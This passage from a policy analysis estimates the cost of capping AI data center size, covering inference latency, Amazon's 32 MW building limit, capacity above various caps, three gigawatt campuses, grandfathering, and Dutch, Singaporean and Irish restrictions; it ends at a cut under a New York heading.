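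A live voice service needs a site on the same continent as its users, though it could be in a different city. The ITU (2003), the United Nations telecommunications agency, advises network planners to keep one-way delay below 400 ms and warns that much shorter delays can affect many voice calls. A site 3,000 km away takes up about 30 ms of that limit. A site on another continent is harder to tolerate. A round trip on Microsoft's network between Virginia and eastern Australia takes about 200 ms, which would be a third of the total wait if the model took 400 ms. Brodsky (2025), in *It's Time To Learn About Latency*, notes that one data center in Singapore could bring everyone in India and Southeast Asia within 70 ms.

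**Robotics and industrial control.** The TechRadar opinion article *Inference pushes AI out of the data center* argues that surgical assistance, industrial safety systems and inspection drones can't wait for a distant site, but it gives no measured limits. The closest firm number comes from virtual reality, where the picture must follow the user's head within 20 ms to prevent motion sickness. On a typical internet route, data can travel to a site about 970 km away and back in 20 ms, which leaves no time for computing. Setting aside 10 ms for computing reduces the distance to about 490 km.

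Even the fastest language model in the Artificial Analysis comparison takes 180 ms, so it would miss a 20 ms deadline even if it ran in the next room. Rare delays are also a problem for safety systems. *Revisiting the Arguments for Edge Computing Research* (2021) found that only 6.7 percent of 650 test locations could reach their closest data center within 10 ms at least 99.9 percent of the time. A machine that must react this fast needs a controller on board or in the same building. It can still use a distant model to decide what to do next, as long as it doesn't rely on that model to stop in time.

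### Serving from several regions

Queueing can delay a request more than sending it across an ocean does. In *WANSpec*, Martin and Dogar (2026) sent tiny prompts from seven Amazon cloud regions to the model Claude 3 Haiku in the same region or others, 40 times every 15 minutes for three days. They did this in August 2025 and again in January 2026, collecting over 900,000 measurements. The typical request was fastest within its own region. But in London, Virginia and Oregon, the 95th percentile delay, which only one request in twenty exceeds, was lowest when requests went to a different continent.

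Martin and Dogar couldn't see inside Amazon's service, so they inferred that queues were the cause. The time needed to open a connection stayed steady throughout the second round, which makes a network fault unlikely. Claude 3 Haiku is an old, small model, and newer ones may run on less crowded chips.

The best router therefore balances distance against the queue at each site. Toniolo and colleagues tested this with two chips in each of three cities (Ashburn in Virginia, Frankfurt and Seoul) and a router in Ashburn. On the first test day, their router had a median time to first token of 491 ms, compared with 627 ms for a simpler router that always sent a conversation to the same site. The 95th percentiles were 1,584 and 1,875 ms. In another experiment, the router learned to ignore queues and sent every request to Ashburn. First tokens arrived quickly, but the slowest complete answers took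 much longer because the chips there were overloaded. The experiment used a small model and cut answers off at 128 tokens, so distance mattered more than it would in most services.

Sharing work across regions also saves money, because people in different time zones are busy at different hours. Xia, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *SkyLB*, studied five regions in a public record of chatbot use. Over the day, demand varied between 2.9-fold and 32.6-fold within individual regions, but only 1.3-fold across all five combined. Buying enough chips for the combined peak cost 40.5 percent less than buying enough for each region's own peak. With a working router and realistic workloads, the saving was 25 percent. Xia and colleagues point out that web search could not be shared this way, because a search takes tens of milliseconds to process and a trip between regions can take 200. A request to a language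 model often takes seconds or tens of seconds, so the trip adds proportionally less delay.

A cap need not lose this saving, because small sites that share requests see the same combined demand as one large campus.

Splitting one copy of a model between distant sites works much less well. *Optimizing Resource Allocation for Geographically-Distributed Inference by Large Language Models* (2025) ran BLOOM, a 176-billion-parameter model, across several clusters. Passing the intermediate result for one token between two clusters took about 0.12 seconds. At that rate a user would get at most eight tokens a second, barely above reading speed. Since a rack or two can hold a complete model, no provider under a 10 MW cap would need to split one between sites.

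### Laws that keep data in one country

Some countries require companies to store or process certain data within their borders. A provider that handles such data needs at least one site in each of those countries, whatever the limit on site size. *The Latency Tax* (Zacchello, 2025), an article for Equinix, lists data sovereignty laws among the reasons companies keep data close to its source. Equinix gains from that trend because it rents out space in dozens of cities, but the laws apply regardless of its commercial interest.

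These laws reduce a cap's added cost, because a provider with a site in each of twenty countries has already given up on one giant campus. A 10 MW site might be all it needs in a small country, but a cap could still force it to build several sites in a large one.

The laws impose their own cost, because a provider can't send protected requests abroad when local chips are busy. By Xia and colleagues' figures, buying enough chips for each region's own peak costs 68 percent more than buying for the combined peak. That is probably too high for a big provider, because the data cover one modest chatbot, and demand swings more in small samples. A large country also has more users to smooth out demand. The provider pays this cost with or without a cap, and its sites within the same country can still share load.

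### Closer to users or closer to power

A cap could move computing closer to users or farther from them. Small sites can run on local power lines near cities, but if developers run short of such places, they will build wherever a utility has a few megawatts to spare.

Moving closer to users brings only a small gain where cloud companies already have many regions. Martin and Dogar (2023) used a worldwide network of volunteers' test devices to compare ordinary cloud regions with "edge" sites, which are small data centers in or near cities.

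| Continent | Median round trip to a cloud region | Median round trip to an edge site |
|---|---|---|
| North America | 12.3 ms | 10.6 ms |
| Europe | 13.3 ms | 7.9 ms |
| Asia | 16.5 ms | 8.1 ms |
| South America | 41.6 ms | 11.6 ms |
| Africa | 47.5 ms | 15.1 ms |

The edge figures are a best case because Martin and Dogar predicted them from the places where cloud companies' networks begin. *From Cloud to Edge* (2021) measured real edge sites in China and found a bigger gain. Over WiFi, the nearest edge site was 10.5 ms away, 19.8 ms closer than the nearest cloud site. Over 4G, the nearest edge site was 34.2 ms away, so using 4G instead of WiFi added 23.7 ms, more than the edge site saved.

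Placing facilities farther from users does limited harm within one country. Microsoft's Texas region is 32 to 38 ms from its Virginia regions, about 37 ms from California and around 50 ms from Washington state. The longest trip between any two of its regions in the mainland United States is 74 ms. Scattering sites around the country could therefore add a few percent to the wait for a quick chat answer. Sending the work overseas would add more, since the round trip from Virginia is about 190 ms to the United Arab Emirates and 240 ms to central India.

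Companies that sell edge computing make stronger claims. Akamai states that distributed sites are "required for low-latency inference", and MDC Data Centers says that training can happen in the middle of nowhere but inference can't. MDC also promises responses in under 10 ms, which can only refer to network delay, because no language model in the Artificial Analysis comparison answers in less than 180 ms. Equinix advertises sites within 10 ms of most internet users. This is plausible given the medians above, but its customers in North America would typically save only a few milliseconds on an answer that takes seconds.

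Akamai also cites a survey in which 30 percent of companies in early AI experiments prioritized proximity, compared with 77 percent of those with AI in core production. Buyers may have needs that the averages hide, such as complying with a strict data law or running a fast voice product. Yet Akamai itself assigns large-scale inference to regional data centers and lighter work to the edge. Similarly, Martin and Dogar's 2026 study shows that Amazon's AI service operated in 30 regions but offered Claude Opus 4.1, then one of the most capable models, in only three. A shortage of suitable chips may partly explain this, but customers used the model despite its limited availability.

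A gigawatt campus has no speed advantage in any of these measurements. Delay depends on a site's location, its load and the model it runs, and a 10 MW site can run the same models on the same racks. James Hamilton, the Amazon engineer, has estimated that latency alone would require 30 to 100 cloud regions worldwide, which is an argument for more sites rather than bigger ones. Large campuses are fast enough for most inference, since one in Texas can reach the whole US mainland in about 50 ms, but latency-sensitive services don't need them. A cap would slow answers noticeably only if it left providers so short of chips that users had to queue.

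## Site sizes cloud firms choose and the gigawatt campuses a cap would affect

Amazon once capped the size of its own data centers. In November 2014, James Hamilton told a company conference that a typical Amazon data center used 25 to 30 MW and held 50,000 to 80,000 servers, according to AIwire's *A Rare Peek Into The Massive Scale of AWS*. Amazon could have built up to 60 MW, but going from 2,000 racks to 2,500 did little to reduce costs. Hamilton wrote in *How Many Data Centers Needed World-Wide* in April 2017 that Amazon could easily build 100 MW facilities but chose to stop at around 32 MW.

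No law required this, and Amazon was not yet building for large AI training runs, so the choice is good evidence of the size a cloud company prefers for ordinary computing.

### Why Amazon stopped near 32 MW

Hamilton argues that the savings from a bigger building rise only logarithmically, while the damage from losing it rises in direct proportion to its size. Floods and fires can disable a whole data center, and beyond some size the operator can no longer hide the loss from customers. Hamilton calls the capacity lost in one failure the "blast radius". He thought probably nobody would have noticed if Amazon had built to 100 MW and kept the savings, but the slight gain wasn't worth a small chance of a very large failure.

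Hamilton gave no costs, but the trend in construction prices estimated earlier allows a rough check. It implies $10.7 million per megawatt at 32 MW and $9.8 million at 100 MW. Suppose an operator always keeps enough spare capacity in a region to survive losing one building. If S is the size of a building, D the region's demand and c the construction cost per megawatt, then:

cost per useful megawatt = c × (1 + S / D)

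| Demand in the region | 32 MW buildings | 100 MW buildings |
|---|---|---|
| 320 MW | $11.8 million | $12.9 million |
| 3,200 MW | $10.8 million | $10.1 million |

Small buildings are cheaper in the small region because the spare building is smaller. In the large region, the spare adds little to the total cost, and bigger buildings are cheaper. Counting the servers inside the spare building would make small buildings relatively cheaper. Hamilton expected Amazon's limit to change over time, and these calculations suggest it should rise as regions grow.

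A facility cap would apply to a whole campus, unlike Amazon's limit, which applied to a single building. In 2014 each availability zone had between one and six data centers, and each data center belonged to only one zone. The northern Virginia region had five zones a couple of kilometers apart. Data took less than two milliseconds to travel between them, so a customer could save the same record in two zones at once. Hamilton preferred at least three facilities per region because three need less spare capacity than two, as with substation transformers.

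A zone of six 30 MW buildings totals 180 MW. If all six were on one piece of land, a 100 MW cap would forbid the zone even though each building is far below the limit. A 10 MW cap would be a third of the size Amazon chose for a single building.

### What made sites grow

The first seven buildings at Amazon's campus in New Carlisle, Indiana, used about 525 MW, or 75 MW each, according to *These Data Centers Are Getting Really, Really Big*. Amazon planned 23 more, for a total of 2.2 GW. Each building is a little over twice as big as the ones Hamilton described, but Amazon is putting thirty of them on one campus.

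Training is one reason to build campuses this large. Amazon said it had reserved all of the campus's power for Anthropic to train its Claude models. A training run benefits from having its chips close together. An outage also does less harm, because the developer loses time and resumes from the last saved copy of the model, but no customer's website goes down. Analysts at S&P Global (2026) write that training accounts for most of the data center capacity planned for the near future.

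Scarce power is another reason to build very large campuses. According to Uptime Institute's *Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels* (2026), the seven largest proposed campuses would together have 45 GW of their own generation, and all seven would use natural gas. A developer that has paid for a pipeline and a power plant has good reason to put as much computing beside them as they can supply. In *Hyperscale colocation*, O'Brien and Lawrence (2023) described the same logic in the first wave of gigawatt plans, whose tenants would share substations, fiber and renewable generation. On-site power explains the largest campuses better than the typical large site, since about two-thirds of the proposals above 100 MW in 2025 would rely on the grid alone.

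Speed is another reason to expand an existing campus. Large AI sites take between just over a year and 3.6 years to go from construction to operation (GlobeSt, *A new map tracks the race to build massive AI data centers*, 2026). The steps before construction can take as long again. *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled* (Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros, SemiAnalysis, 2026) puts the time from buying land to delivering a data center at more than four years in some cases. A developer with zoning, roads and a utility contract in place can skip much of the work before construction for its next building. In the first quarter of 2026, established American developers concentrated on projects they already had (Connelly, *US data centre developers prioritise existing project pipelines*, Wood Mackenzie, 2026).

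There is less evidence that larger sites cost less. Connelly reports that developers of smaller projects cite higher costs per megawatt but gives no figure, and small developers' weaker bargaining power could also explain the difference. Construction prices per megawatt do not fall measurably above 100 MW, so cost alone is unlikely to explain why firms build campuses ten times that size.

Epoch AI's June 2026 list of sites included 15 Google sites that were already running or due to open by August. The largest, in Pryor, Oklahoma, had about 310,000 H100-equivalents, less than half as many as New Carlisle. Google trains some of the world's most capable models, so even a leading developer could manage with medium-sized sites if it could link them. But Google is moving to larger sites. Epoch AI expected its Goodnight site to reach 2 million H100-equivalents in October 2027.

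Companies that rent out chips also accept much smaller sites. Globaia (2026), a data visualization group, republished Epoch AI's records for 86 sites as they stood in September. CoreWeave has 28 MW in a rebuilt data center in Dalton, Georgia, and 42 MW in Norway. Firmus runs 41 MW in Melbourne, and Microsoft has a 47 MW site in San Antonio. All four sites use recent Nvidia chips and would be legal under a 100 MW cap but not under a 10 MW cap.

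Current site sizes therefore reflect training and the search for power more than the cost of serving customers. Training and serving are hard to separate because companies move chips between them. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) notes that operators can divide a site among many users and workloads. Some campuses built for training will later run finished models, and their owners would then lose something if a cap forced the campuses to shrink.

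### How much capacity lies above each cap

Epoch AI's *Data centers* tracked 99 sites with 15.7 GW of IT capacity as of late November 2026. The two sites above 1 GW, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis (1,246 MW) and New Carlisle (1,037 MW), held 15 percent of that capacity. A 1 GW cap would let each site keep its first gigawatt, so only 283 MW, or 2 percent of the tracked capacity, would have to move.

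The same approach gives a minimum for the lower caps. Under a 100 MW cap, 99 sites could hold at most 9.9 GW, so at least 5.8 GW would have to move. The real amount must be higher, because sites below 100 MW don't use their full allowance. In Epoch AI's June list, about 28 of the 43 sites due to be running by autumn would exceed 100 MW, and they held 85 to 90 percent of the computing power. If that share also applies to the November total, and 30 to 60 of the 99 sites exceed the cap, 7 to 11 GW would have to move.

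The full planned size of sites where construction has started is the best guide to future capacity. That came to 35.7 GW across Globaia's 86 sites, nearly all of it due by the end of 2028. The five largest plans total 9.1 GW, so a cap of 1 GW per site would block at least 4.1 GW.

| Cap | Capacity over the cap in November 2026 | Capacity over the cap once sites under way are complete |
|---|---|---|
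| 10 MW | At least 14.7 GW (94%) | At least 34.8 GW (98%) |
| 100 MW | 7 to 11 GW (45% to 70%) | At least 27.1 GW (76%) |
| 1 GW | 0.28 GW (2%) | At least 4.1 GW (11%) |

These shares are too high for the industry as a whole, because Epoch AI mostly tracks sites that will reach about 100 MW and finds smaller ones harder to spot. In September, it estimated that its data covered 44 percent of the world's AI computing power. Even if every other site were small, sites above 100 MW would hold nearly 40 percent of that power. The estimates for single sites are also rough. Epoch AI reports that about 80 percent of them fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, so OpenAI's 824 MW site in Abilene could already be over a gigawatt.

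How a law defines a site could change these totals more than the measurement errors do. Epoch AI groups buildings that share an owner or operator and are usually less than 10 km apart. A law that used the same rule would treat several of Amazon's availability zones as one site. Data Center Richness' *Data Centers 2026* describes Google's operations around Omaha and around Columbus, Ohio, as clusters of several campuses. SemiAnalysis estimates that the Columbus cluster has more than a gigawatt, about half of it for AI. Whether a 1 GW cap applied there would depend on whether the law counted the whole cluster and included ordinary cloud servers. A rule that counted only land and ignored ownership could combine Meta's campus in New Albany with Google's across the street.

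A fixed cap would affect more sites each year. If the record for power at one site kept doubling every ten months from 1,246 MW, the largest site would pass 4 GW by mid-2028. The largest site under construction, Microsoft's Fairwater in Wisconsin, should reach only 2,263 MW by then. Either developers will enlarge their current plans or the trend will slow.

### Announced projects and financed ones

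Announcements add up to far more than companies are building.

| Stage | Capacity | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Running, tracked AI sites worldwide | 15.7 GW | Epoch AI |
| Running or under way, tracked AI sites worldwide | 35.7 GW | Globaia |
| Past permitting, all US data centers | About 106 GW | Connelly |
| Disclosed, all US data centers | 331 GW | Connelly |
| Proposed since 2021, sites above 100 MW worldwide | 306 GW | Uptime Institute |

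The first two rows count only computing equipment and the others may include cooling, but this difference explains little of the gap. Uptime Institute expects developers to build half of the proposed giant sites and use about 77 GW, a quarter of the proposed power. Just over half of the proposals from 2021 to 2024 are already stalled, delayed, uncertain or canceled.

The largest projects are the least certain to be built. Connelly finds that 53 percent of American projects are past permitting but account for only 32 percent of the capacity, so the average project past that stage is about 40 percent as big as the average project still waiting. According to the Uptime Institute, the average proposal above 100 MW grew from 500 MW in 2021–2024 to more than 1,400 MW in 2025. *Why Half of All Planned Mega Data Centers May Never Be Built* (Robb, 2026) reports that Britt Burt of Industrial Info Resources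 counted more than 70 AI sites above a gigawatt announced within a year. A 1 GW cap would rule out most of these as planned, but many would never have opened anyway, and canceling an announcement costs its developer very little.

Data City in Texas, at 5 GW, is one of the seven largest proposals Uptime Institute lists. Its developer promised 300 MW in 2026, but Knuhtsen and colleagues found no physical progress in satellite images and little on the developer's website except a contact button.

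Analysts disagree about how much data center capacity is under construction. Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026) reports the research firm Sightline Climate's estimate that 5 GW due in 2026 was being built, while up to 11 GW showed no sign of construction. Knuhtsen and colleagues reply that the two largest hyperscalers alone were building more than 5 GW. MSCI's *Capital Trends* (2026) supports them, since it reports over 12 GW of American construction starts in 2025, even excluding data centers that companies build for themselves.

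Only about $725 billion, or 29 percent, of the $2.5 trillion global pipeline in GlobalData's *Project Insight Global Data Center Construction* is in or near construction. In Connelly's data, 6 percent of American projects account for 42 percent of disclosed spending, so a cap that affected a few dozen campuses could affect a large share of investment.

### Three campuses under a cap

The campuses below are at different stages. The last row is calculated from the average cost in Globaia's data, about $38 million per megawatt including chips.

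| | Hyperion, Louisiana | New Carlisle, Indiana | Stargate New Mexico |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner | Blue Owl funds (80%) and Meta (20%) | Amazon | Oracle |
| User | Meta | Anthropic | OpenAI |
| Stage | Under construction | Running and expanding | Waiting for gas supply |
| IT capacity in November 2026 | None | 1,037 MW | None |
| IT capacity planned for 2028 | 1,632 MW | 1,925 MW | 1,750 MW |
| Approximate cost at that size | $62 billion | $73 billion | $66 billion |

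Hyperion has the most complicated financing. In October 2025, Meta (2025) announced a joint venture with funds managed by Blue Owl Capital, an investment firm, to spend about $27 billion, excluding chips, on buildings, power, cooling and network connections. Blue Owl raised part of its share by selling bonds in the largest private debt offering ever, according to Fortune's *Meta's $27 billion bet* (2025). The asset manager BlackRock bought more than $3 billion of the bonds. *Meta reaches $50 billion investment in 5-gigawatt Louisiana data center* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) reports that Meta has since raised its infrastructure budget for the campus from $10 billion to $50 billion and plans for 5 GW. Uptime Institute lists the campus at 7 GW, while Epoch AI's much lower figure counts only the capacity it expects by 2028.

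If the $27 billion pays for the 1,632 MW, a 100 MW cap would leave about $25 billion of buildings and equipment unused, and a 1 GW cap would leave about $10 billion unused. Meta could send the chips elsewhere because it hasn't installed them yet.

The leases determine who would bear the loss from a cap. Meta rents the whole campus for an initial four years with options to extend. Leases of this kind usually last at least ten years, according to the property news site Bisnow. The investor findvalue23 writes in *Study* that the leases start in June 2029 and can run for five periods of four years. If Meta leaves within the first 16 years of operation, it may owe the joint venture a payment based on the campus's value at the time, up to a fixed maximum. A cap would sharply reduce that value. Meta would pay up to the maximum, then Blue Owl's investors would lose money, and then the bondholders.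 A cap with several years' notice would let Meta leave at the end of a lease period without breaking the contract.

Some of the loss could also fall on Louisiana households. The utility Entergy plans ten gas plants for Hyperion. *Entergy's Meta gas plant costs soar as utility seeks approval* (Hawkins, 2026) reports that one is already over budget and that Entergy is preparing to ask regulators to approve seven more. If ten plants are meant to supply roughly 5 GW, a 1 GW site would need two or three. A cap passed before regulators approve the other seven would stop them at little cost, but one passed after Entergy had built them would be much more expensive. *Entergy's data center-driven natural gas buildout will cost Louisiana residents* (IEEFA, 2026) says that Entergy's customers are liable for plants that are no longer needed. IEEFA, an energy research institute, generally opposes new gas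 plants. Entergy could reduce the loss by selling at least some of the plants' output to other customers.

New Carlisle is simpler because Amazon owns it. A 1 GW cap would force Amazon to switch off 37 MW, about half a building, and cancel nearly 900 MW of later phases. A 100 MW cap would leave one of about fourteen buildings running. The others cost about $13 billion, at $14 million per megawatt for everything except the chips and servers. Epoch AI's June list names Anthropic as a user of five other sites, but all five are probably above 100 MW too, so Anthropic couldn't simply move its work to them under that cap.

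A cap would cause the smallest loss at the New Mexico campus. Oracle told investors in June 2026 that it would deliver capacity there in the first half of 2027, but Knuhtsen and colleagues expect no power at the site before 2029. The plan depends on a new pipeline carrying 400,000 million British thermal units of gas a day. The state refused to let the pipeline cross state land, and federal regulators opened a full review. At 50 percent efficiency, that much gas would generate about 2.4 GW. A 100 MW site would need about 6 percent of it, so a cap at that level would remove the reason for the pipeline. Oracle would lose what it had spent on land, design and early construction, but could use its fuel cells elsewhere.

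Oracle's application for an air permit also suggests how developers might respond to a cap. The original design had two separate gas power systems, each of which would emit just under the 250 tons of nitrogen oxides a year that trigger stricter rules. State officials calculated that the systems could emit up to 521 and 388 tons, and would not accept limits so close to the threshold. A regulator enforcing a facility cap should expect similar designs, such as two 99 MW sites on either side of a road.

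### Applying a cap to sites that already exist

Legislators could apply a cap immediately, apply it after a notice period, or permanently exempt existing sites (grandfathering). An owner risks losing its buildings, but it can move its chips elsewhere.

Chips still lose $7.2 million in value per megawatt each year while they sit idle waiting for a new site, so the loss on them could soon match the loss on the abandoned buildings. The table covers only capacity that Epoch AI tracked in November 2026. It assumes that buildings cost $14 million per megawatt and lose value evenly over 15 years, and that five years' notice gives owners time to use their current chips on site until they wear out.

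| Cap | Buildings lost if applied at once | Idle chips, per year | Buildings lost after five years' notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 MW | $206 billion | $106 billion | $137 billion |
| 100 MW | $100 billion to $150 billion | $50 billion to $80 billion | $65 billion to $100 billion |
| 1 GW | $4 billion | $2 billion | $3 billion |

If a 100 MW cap applied immediately, owners would have to move 7 to 11 GW of chips to other sites. The world added nearly 6 GW of data centers in 2025, so at that pace finding space would take more than a year even if nobody else needed any. Some owners could recover part of the loss by filling the old buildings with ordinary cloud servers, which an AI cap might not cover.

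Five years' notice of a cap would eliminate nearly all of the idle-chip cost but only a third of the building cost. Chips have short lives, so owners can keep running them where they are and install the replacements at smaller sites. The notice would also give developers time to rush more large sites into service, unless the cap applied to new construction from the start.

Grandfathering would avoid these losses only at sites that qualify. If only running capacity counts, developers would lose what they have spent on later phases. Globaia's data show 22 GW still to open at sites under construction. That capacity costs about $310 billion to build and equip, and a 100 MW cap would block most of it. For every 10% of that sum already spent, up to $31 billion would be at risk. A 1 GW cap would affect at least 3.8 GW of later phases, which cost $53 billion to build and equip, so nearly all the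 cost of that cap would come from unfinished buildings.

If sites under construction also qualify for the exemption, hardly any capital is at risk, but companies could still complete all 35.7 GW. If a permit is enough, the exemption would cover up to 106 GW in the United States alone. Exempting every proposed site would reward speculation, because Knuhtsen and colleagues report that developers have filed grid requests for more than a terawatt of American projects, most of them highly speculative. A cut-off based on money spent or equipment installed by a past date would be much harder to exploit than one based on paperwork.

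The gas plants planned for data centers raise the same issue. Axios' *A stunning U.S. gas build-out is coming* (2026) reports 189 GW of them in the United States by mid-2026, double the figure six months earlier, though many are still only proposals. A developer that has ordered turbines could probably resell them, since buyers wait years for new ones, but a finished plant in a remote place has few customers besides the data center.

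Grandfathering would also favor companies that built early. Nobody else could open a gigawatt campus, so the owners of existing ones could charge more for space, especially to companies training large models. Higher prices would affect inference providers less because they can run their models at small sites. The exempt campuses would still be the largest in the world, which would defeat much of the cap's safety purpose.

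### What smaller sites do for resilience

Hamilton's argument counts in favor of a cap, because smaller sites limit the damage from each failure. They don't necessarily reduce total downtime. Suppose each site fails for one day every ten years. A gigawatt campus then loses 1,000 megawatt-days per decade, and so do ten 100 MW sites. But a company with ten sites loses only a tenth of its capacity at a time, which its other sites can often absorb.

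Smaller sites would save a company that insists on full backup a large amount. A second gigawatt campus would cost $8.5 billion a year to own and run, while an eleventh 100 MW site would cost $850 million. Using 10 MW sites would save another $765 million a year for each gigawatt in use, a little more than the highest estimate of what a 10 MW cap adds in construction, staff, cooling and fiber. But few AI companies keep a spare gigawatt campus idle when chips are scarce. Most large providers already use several campuses, so they would have fewer bad outages rather than lower spending.

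Location matters as much as size. O'Brien and Lawrence note that regulators already worried in 2023 about how many data centers depended on a few hotspots, and they expected gigawatt campuses in new places to spread the risk. Ten small sites on the same stretch of grid can lose power together. A faulty software update can stop all of a company's sites wherever they are. Hamilton advised keeping every zone in constant use, because engineers tend to update one side and forget the other, and an idle backup may not work when needed.

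## What happened where governments restricted large data centers

The Netherlands already has a rule much like a facility cap. Since January 2024, its municipalities have had to refuse new data centers with more than 10 hectares of built floor area and a grid connection of 70 MW or more, except in two designated areas. Singapore, Ireland and New York have restricted data centers in other ways. These governments wanted to protect land, water, power grids and household electricity bills, not to control advanced AI. Developers had to decide whether to wait, shrink their projects, redesign them or build elsewhere, and they would face most of the same choices under a facility cap.

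| Place | Rule | Dates | Size threshold | Type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amsterdam | City freeze on data centers | One year from July 2019 | None | Complete pause |
| Singapore | Freeze, then competition for limited capacity | 2019 to January 2022, then the competition | None | Complete pause, then a limit on total growth |
| Ireland | Conditions on grid connections | Since November 2021 | No maximum size | Limit by location and power supply |
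| Netherlands | Ban outside two areas | Temporary from February 2022, permanent from January 2024 | Over 10 hectares and at least 70 MW | Size cap |
| New York | Freeze on state environmental permits | Since July 2026 | 50 MW | Temporary size cap |

New York's order works as a temporary size cap because developers can still build sites below 50 MW, although news reports call it a moratorium. The Dutch and New York thresholds apply to the total power a site can draw. At a PUE of 1.14, they correspond to about 61 MW and 44 MW of IT capacity.

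### The Dutch size limit

The decree's official text, *Besluit van 20 december 2023, houdende wijziging van Besluit kwaliteit leefomgeving* (Staatsblad, 2023), explains why it uses the figures of 70 MW and 10 hectares. At around 70 MW, a data center usually needs a direct connection to the high-voltage grid, which affects everyone else on the network. A single-story data center with that much power covers about 10 hectares. The government wanted to single out very large sites, of which European countries have only a few each.

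The ban applies only to sites that meet both conditions. Several smaller data centers in one place count as one if a single company owns or controls them and uses them as a unit, according to Staatscourant (2022), the government gazette that published the first version of the rule. So a developer can't avoid the ban by dividing a campus into separate buildings.

Developers can avoid the Dutch national ban on large data centers by building upward. In Tweede Kamer's *Vragen van de leden Kostić en Teunissen* (2026), written answers to the Dutch parliament, the planning minister confirms that three towers planned for Microsoft in Amsterdam will have connections of 33 MW each, or 99 MW in total. The ban doesn't apply because the towers have less than 10 hectares of built floor area. The developer also had a building permit before the ban began. The developer applied for it in December 2019, during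 Amsterdam's own pause, and received it in November 2020, after the pause had ended. The decree's explanatory notes accept that multi-story sites can fit more power on less land and fall outside the rule, a gap that a cap written only in megawatts would not have.

The government also prevented a rush of applications by imposing a freeze on February 16, 2022, the day it announced the policy. It renewed the freeze twice while it wrote the permanent rule. Existing sites and those with permits were exempt, but anyone who applied after the announcement could not get a permit. Owners who lose income or property value because of the ban can ask their municipality for compensation, and the municipality can pass the cost on to the national government. A facility cap on the same terms would move part of its cost from cloud companies to taxpayers.

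The two exempt areas are Eemshaven, in the municipality of Het Hogeland, and Agriport A7, in Hollands Kroon. Both municipalities already had very large data centers. So far, the limit has affected the location of large projects more than their number. A Google subsidiary has acquired 50 hectares at Agriport A7 for a new very large data center, according to Commissie mer, the Dutch commission that reviews environmental assessments. Cushman & Wakefield reported in April 2026 that the industry's trade association still expected developers to build at least seven very large data centers in the country, many of which already had permits.

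### Singapore and Ireland

Singapore stopped releasing state land for new data centers in 2019, when existing ones used about 7 percent of the country's electricity. It lifted the pause in January 2022, but companies now have to compete for a fixed amount of new capacity. In the first round, bidders had to promise a power usage effectiveness (PUE) of 1.3 or lower. In July 2023 the government awarded about 80 MW to four bidders, including Microsoft and Equinix. It announced in 2024 that it would make room for at least 300 MW more. Because this system limits total growth, a company can't get more capacity by splitting one large site into ten small ones.

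Ireland's restrictions depend on where a data center is and how it gets power. In November 2021 the energy regulator told grid companies to consider whether the grid at an applicant's location had spare capacity, whether the site would have its own generation, and whether it could cut its demand during shortages. EirGrid, the national grid operator, then indicated that it would offer no new connections around Dublin until 2028. In December 2025 the regulator replaced this near-freeze with a policy that lets new data centers connect if they provide generation or storage to match their demand.

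If that generation costs $2,000 per kilowatt, it adds about $300,000 per megawatt a year at Epoch AI's recovery factor, or 3.5 percent of the yearly cost of AI capacity. The added cost would actually be smaller, because data centers normally buy backup generators anyway.

Irish data centers kept growing during the freeze by using their existing grid connections. According to Ireland's Central Statistics Office, their share of the country's metered electricity rose from 14 percent in 2021 to 22 percent in 2024. A rule that applies only to new sites can take years to affect total capacity if companies already hold contracts for more power than they use.

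### Growth, rents and relocation

Knight Frank's *Data Centres Global Forecast Report 2026* estimates the IT capacity in operation in each of the world's main data center markets. Knight Frank is a property consultancy that does business with the industry, and its 2027 figures are forecasts.

| Market | 2025 | 2027 forecast | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 1,110 MW | 1,154 MW | 4% |
| Johor, Malaysia | 872 MW | 1,740 MW | 100% |
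| Tokyo | 1,241 MW | 1,656 MW | 33% |
| Dublin | 1,266 MW | 1,421 MW | 12% |
| Amsterdam | 582 MW | 756 MW | 30% |
| Frankfurt | 868 MW | 1,168 MW | 35% |
| Paris | 703 MW | 1,215 MW | 73% |
| London | 1,396 MW | 2,429 MW | 74% |

Growth is slowest in Singapore, which rations total capacity, and Dublin, which restricted grid connections. Amsterdam, which is under a national size cap, is growing almost as fast as Frankfurt, which has no equivalent rule. This fits the idea that a size cap slows building less than a limit on total capacity. But the comparison can't prove it, because Amsterdam and Frankfurt have their own shortages of land and power, and most ordinary data centers around Amsterdam are too small for the cap to affect.

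Johor is across a strait from Singapore. On a typical internet route, a round trip between points 30 km apart takes about 0.6 milliseconds, so a company can serve Singapore from Johor without users noticing the delay. Knight Frank expects Johor to add 868 MW of data center capacity in two years and Singapore to add 44 MW.

Singapore's rules can't explain all of Johor's growth. If Singapore grew at Tokyo's rate, it would add about 370 MW by 2027, or 327 MW more than Knight Frank expects. Even if all 327 MW went to Johor, they would make up less than two-fifths of its growth. The rest presumably comes from cheaper land and power and from rising demand for AI. The calculation leaves out any capacity that moved to Johor before 2025, including during the pause.

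Dublin also appears to be losing share to competing cities. Its share of the combined capacity of the five European cities in the table is forecast to fall from 26 percent in 2025 to 20 percent in 2027, while Amsterdam's is forecast to fall only from 12 to 11 percent.

Rents are harder to interpret. The head of CBRE's Dutch data center business told NVM, the Dutch association of real estate agents, that vacancy around Amsterdam was at a historic low of about 6 percent and that demand was pushing up rents. He said a shortage of power and suitable sites was holding back growth. In a survey of Dutch data centers by Pb7 Research, reported by Computable, 57 percent found it difficult to comply with increasingly strict local rules, up from 23 percent in 2023. But the same survey found that suitable sites had become easier to find, which suggests the size limit was not causing a serious shortage.

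IO+'s *Data center stagnation threatens to cost Dutch economy billions* warns that AI companies and cloud providers could move abroad. The main obstacle it describes is the electricity grid, which will have no room for new connections for years in North Holland and some other areas. North Holland includes Amsterdam and Agriport A7, so a developer could struggle to get power even where the size limit doesn't apply. No independent study appears to have separated the effect of the Dutch limit from the effect of the crowded grid.

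A general shortage of data center capacity could cost inference providers more than having to use small sites. If the shortage raised the cost of buildings and plant by half, from $1.8 million per megawatt a year, a provider would pay another $900,000 per megawatt a year. That increase is about 11 percent of the total yearly cost and exceeds the highest estimate of what a 10 MW cap adds in construction, staff, cooling and fiber.

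### New York's pause

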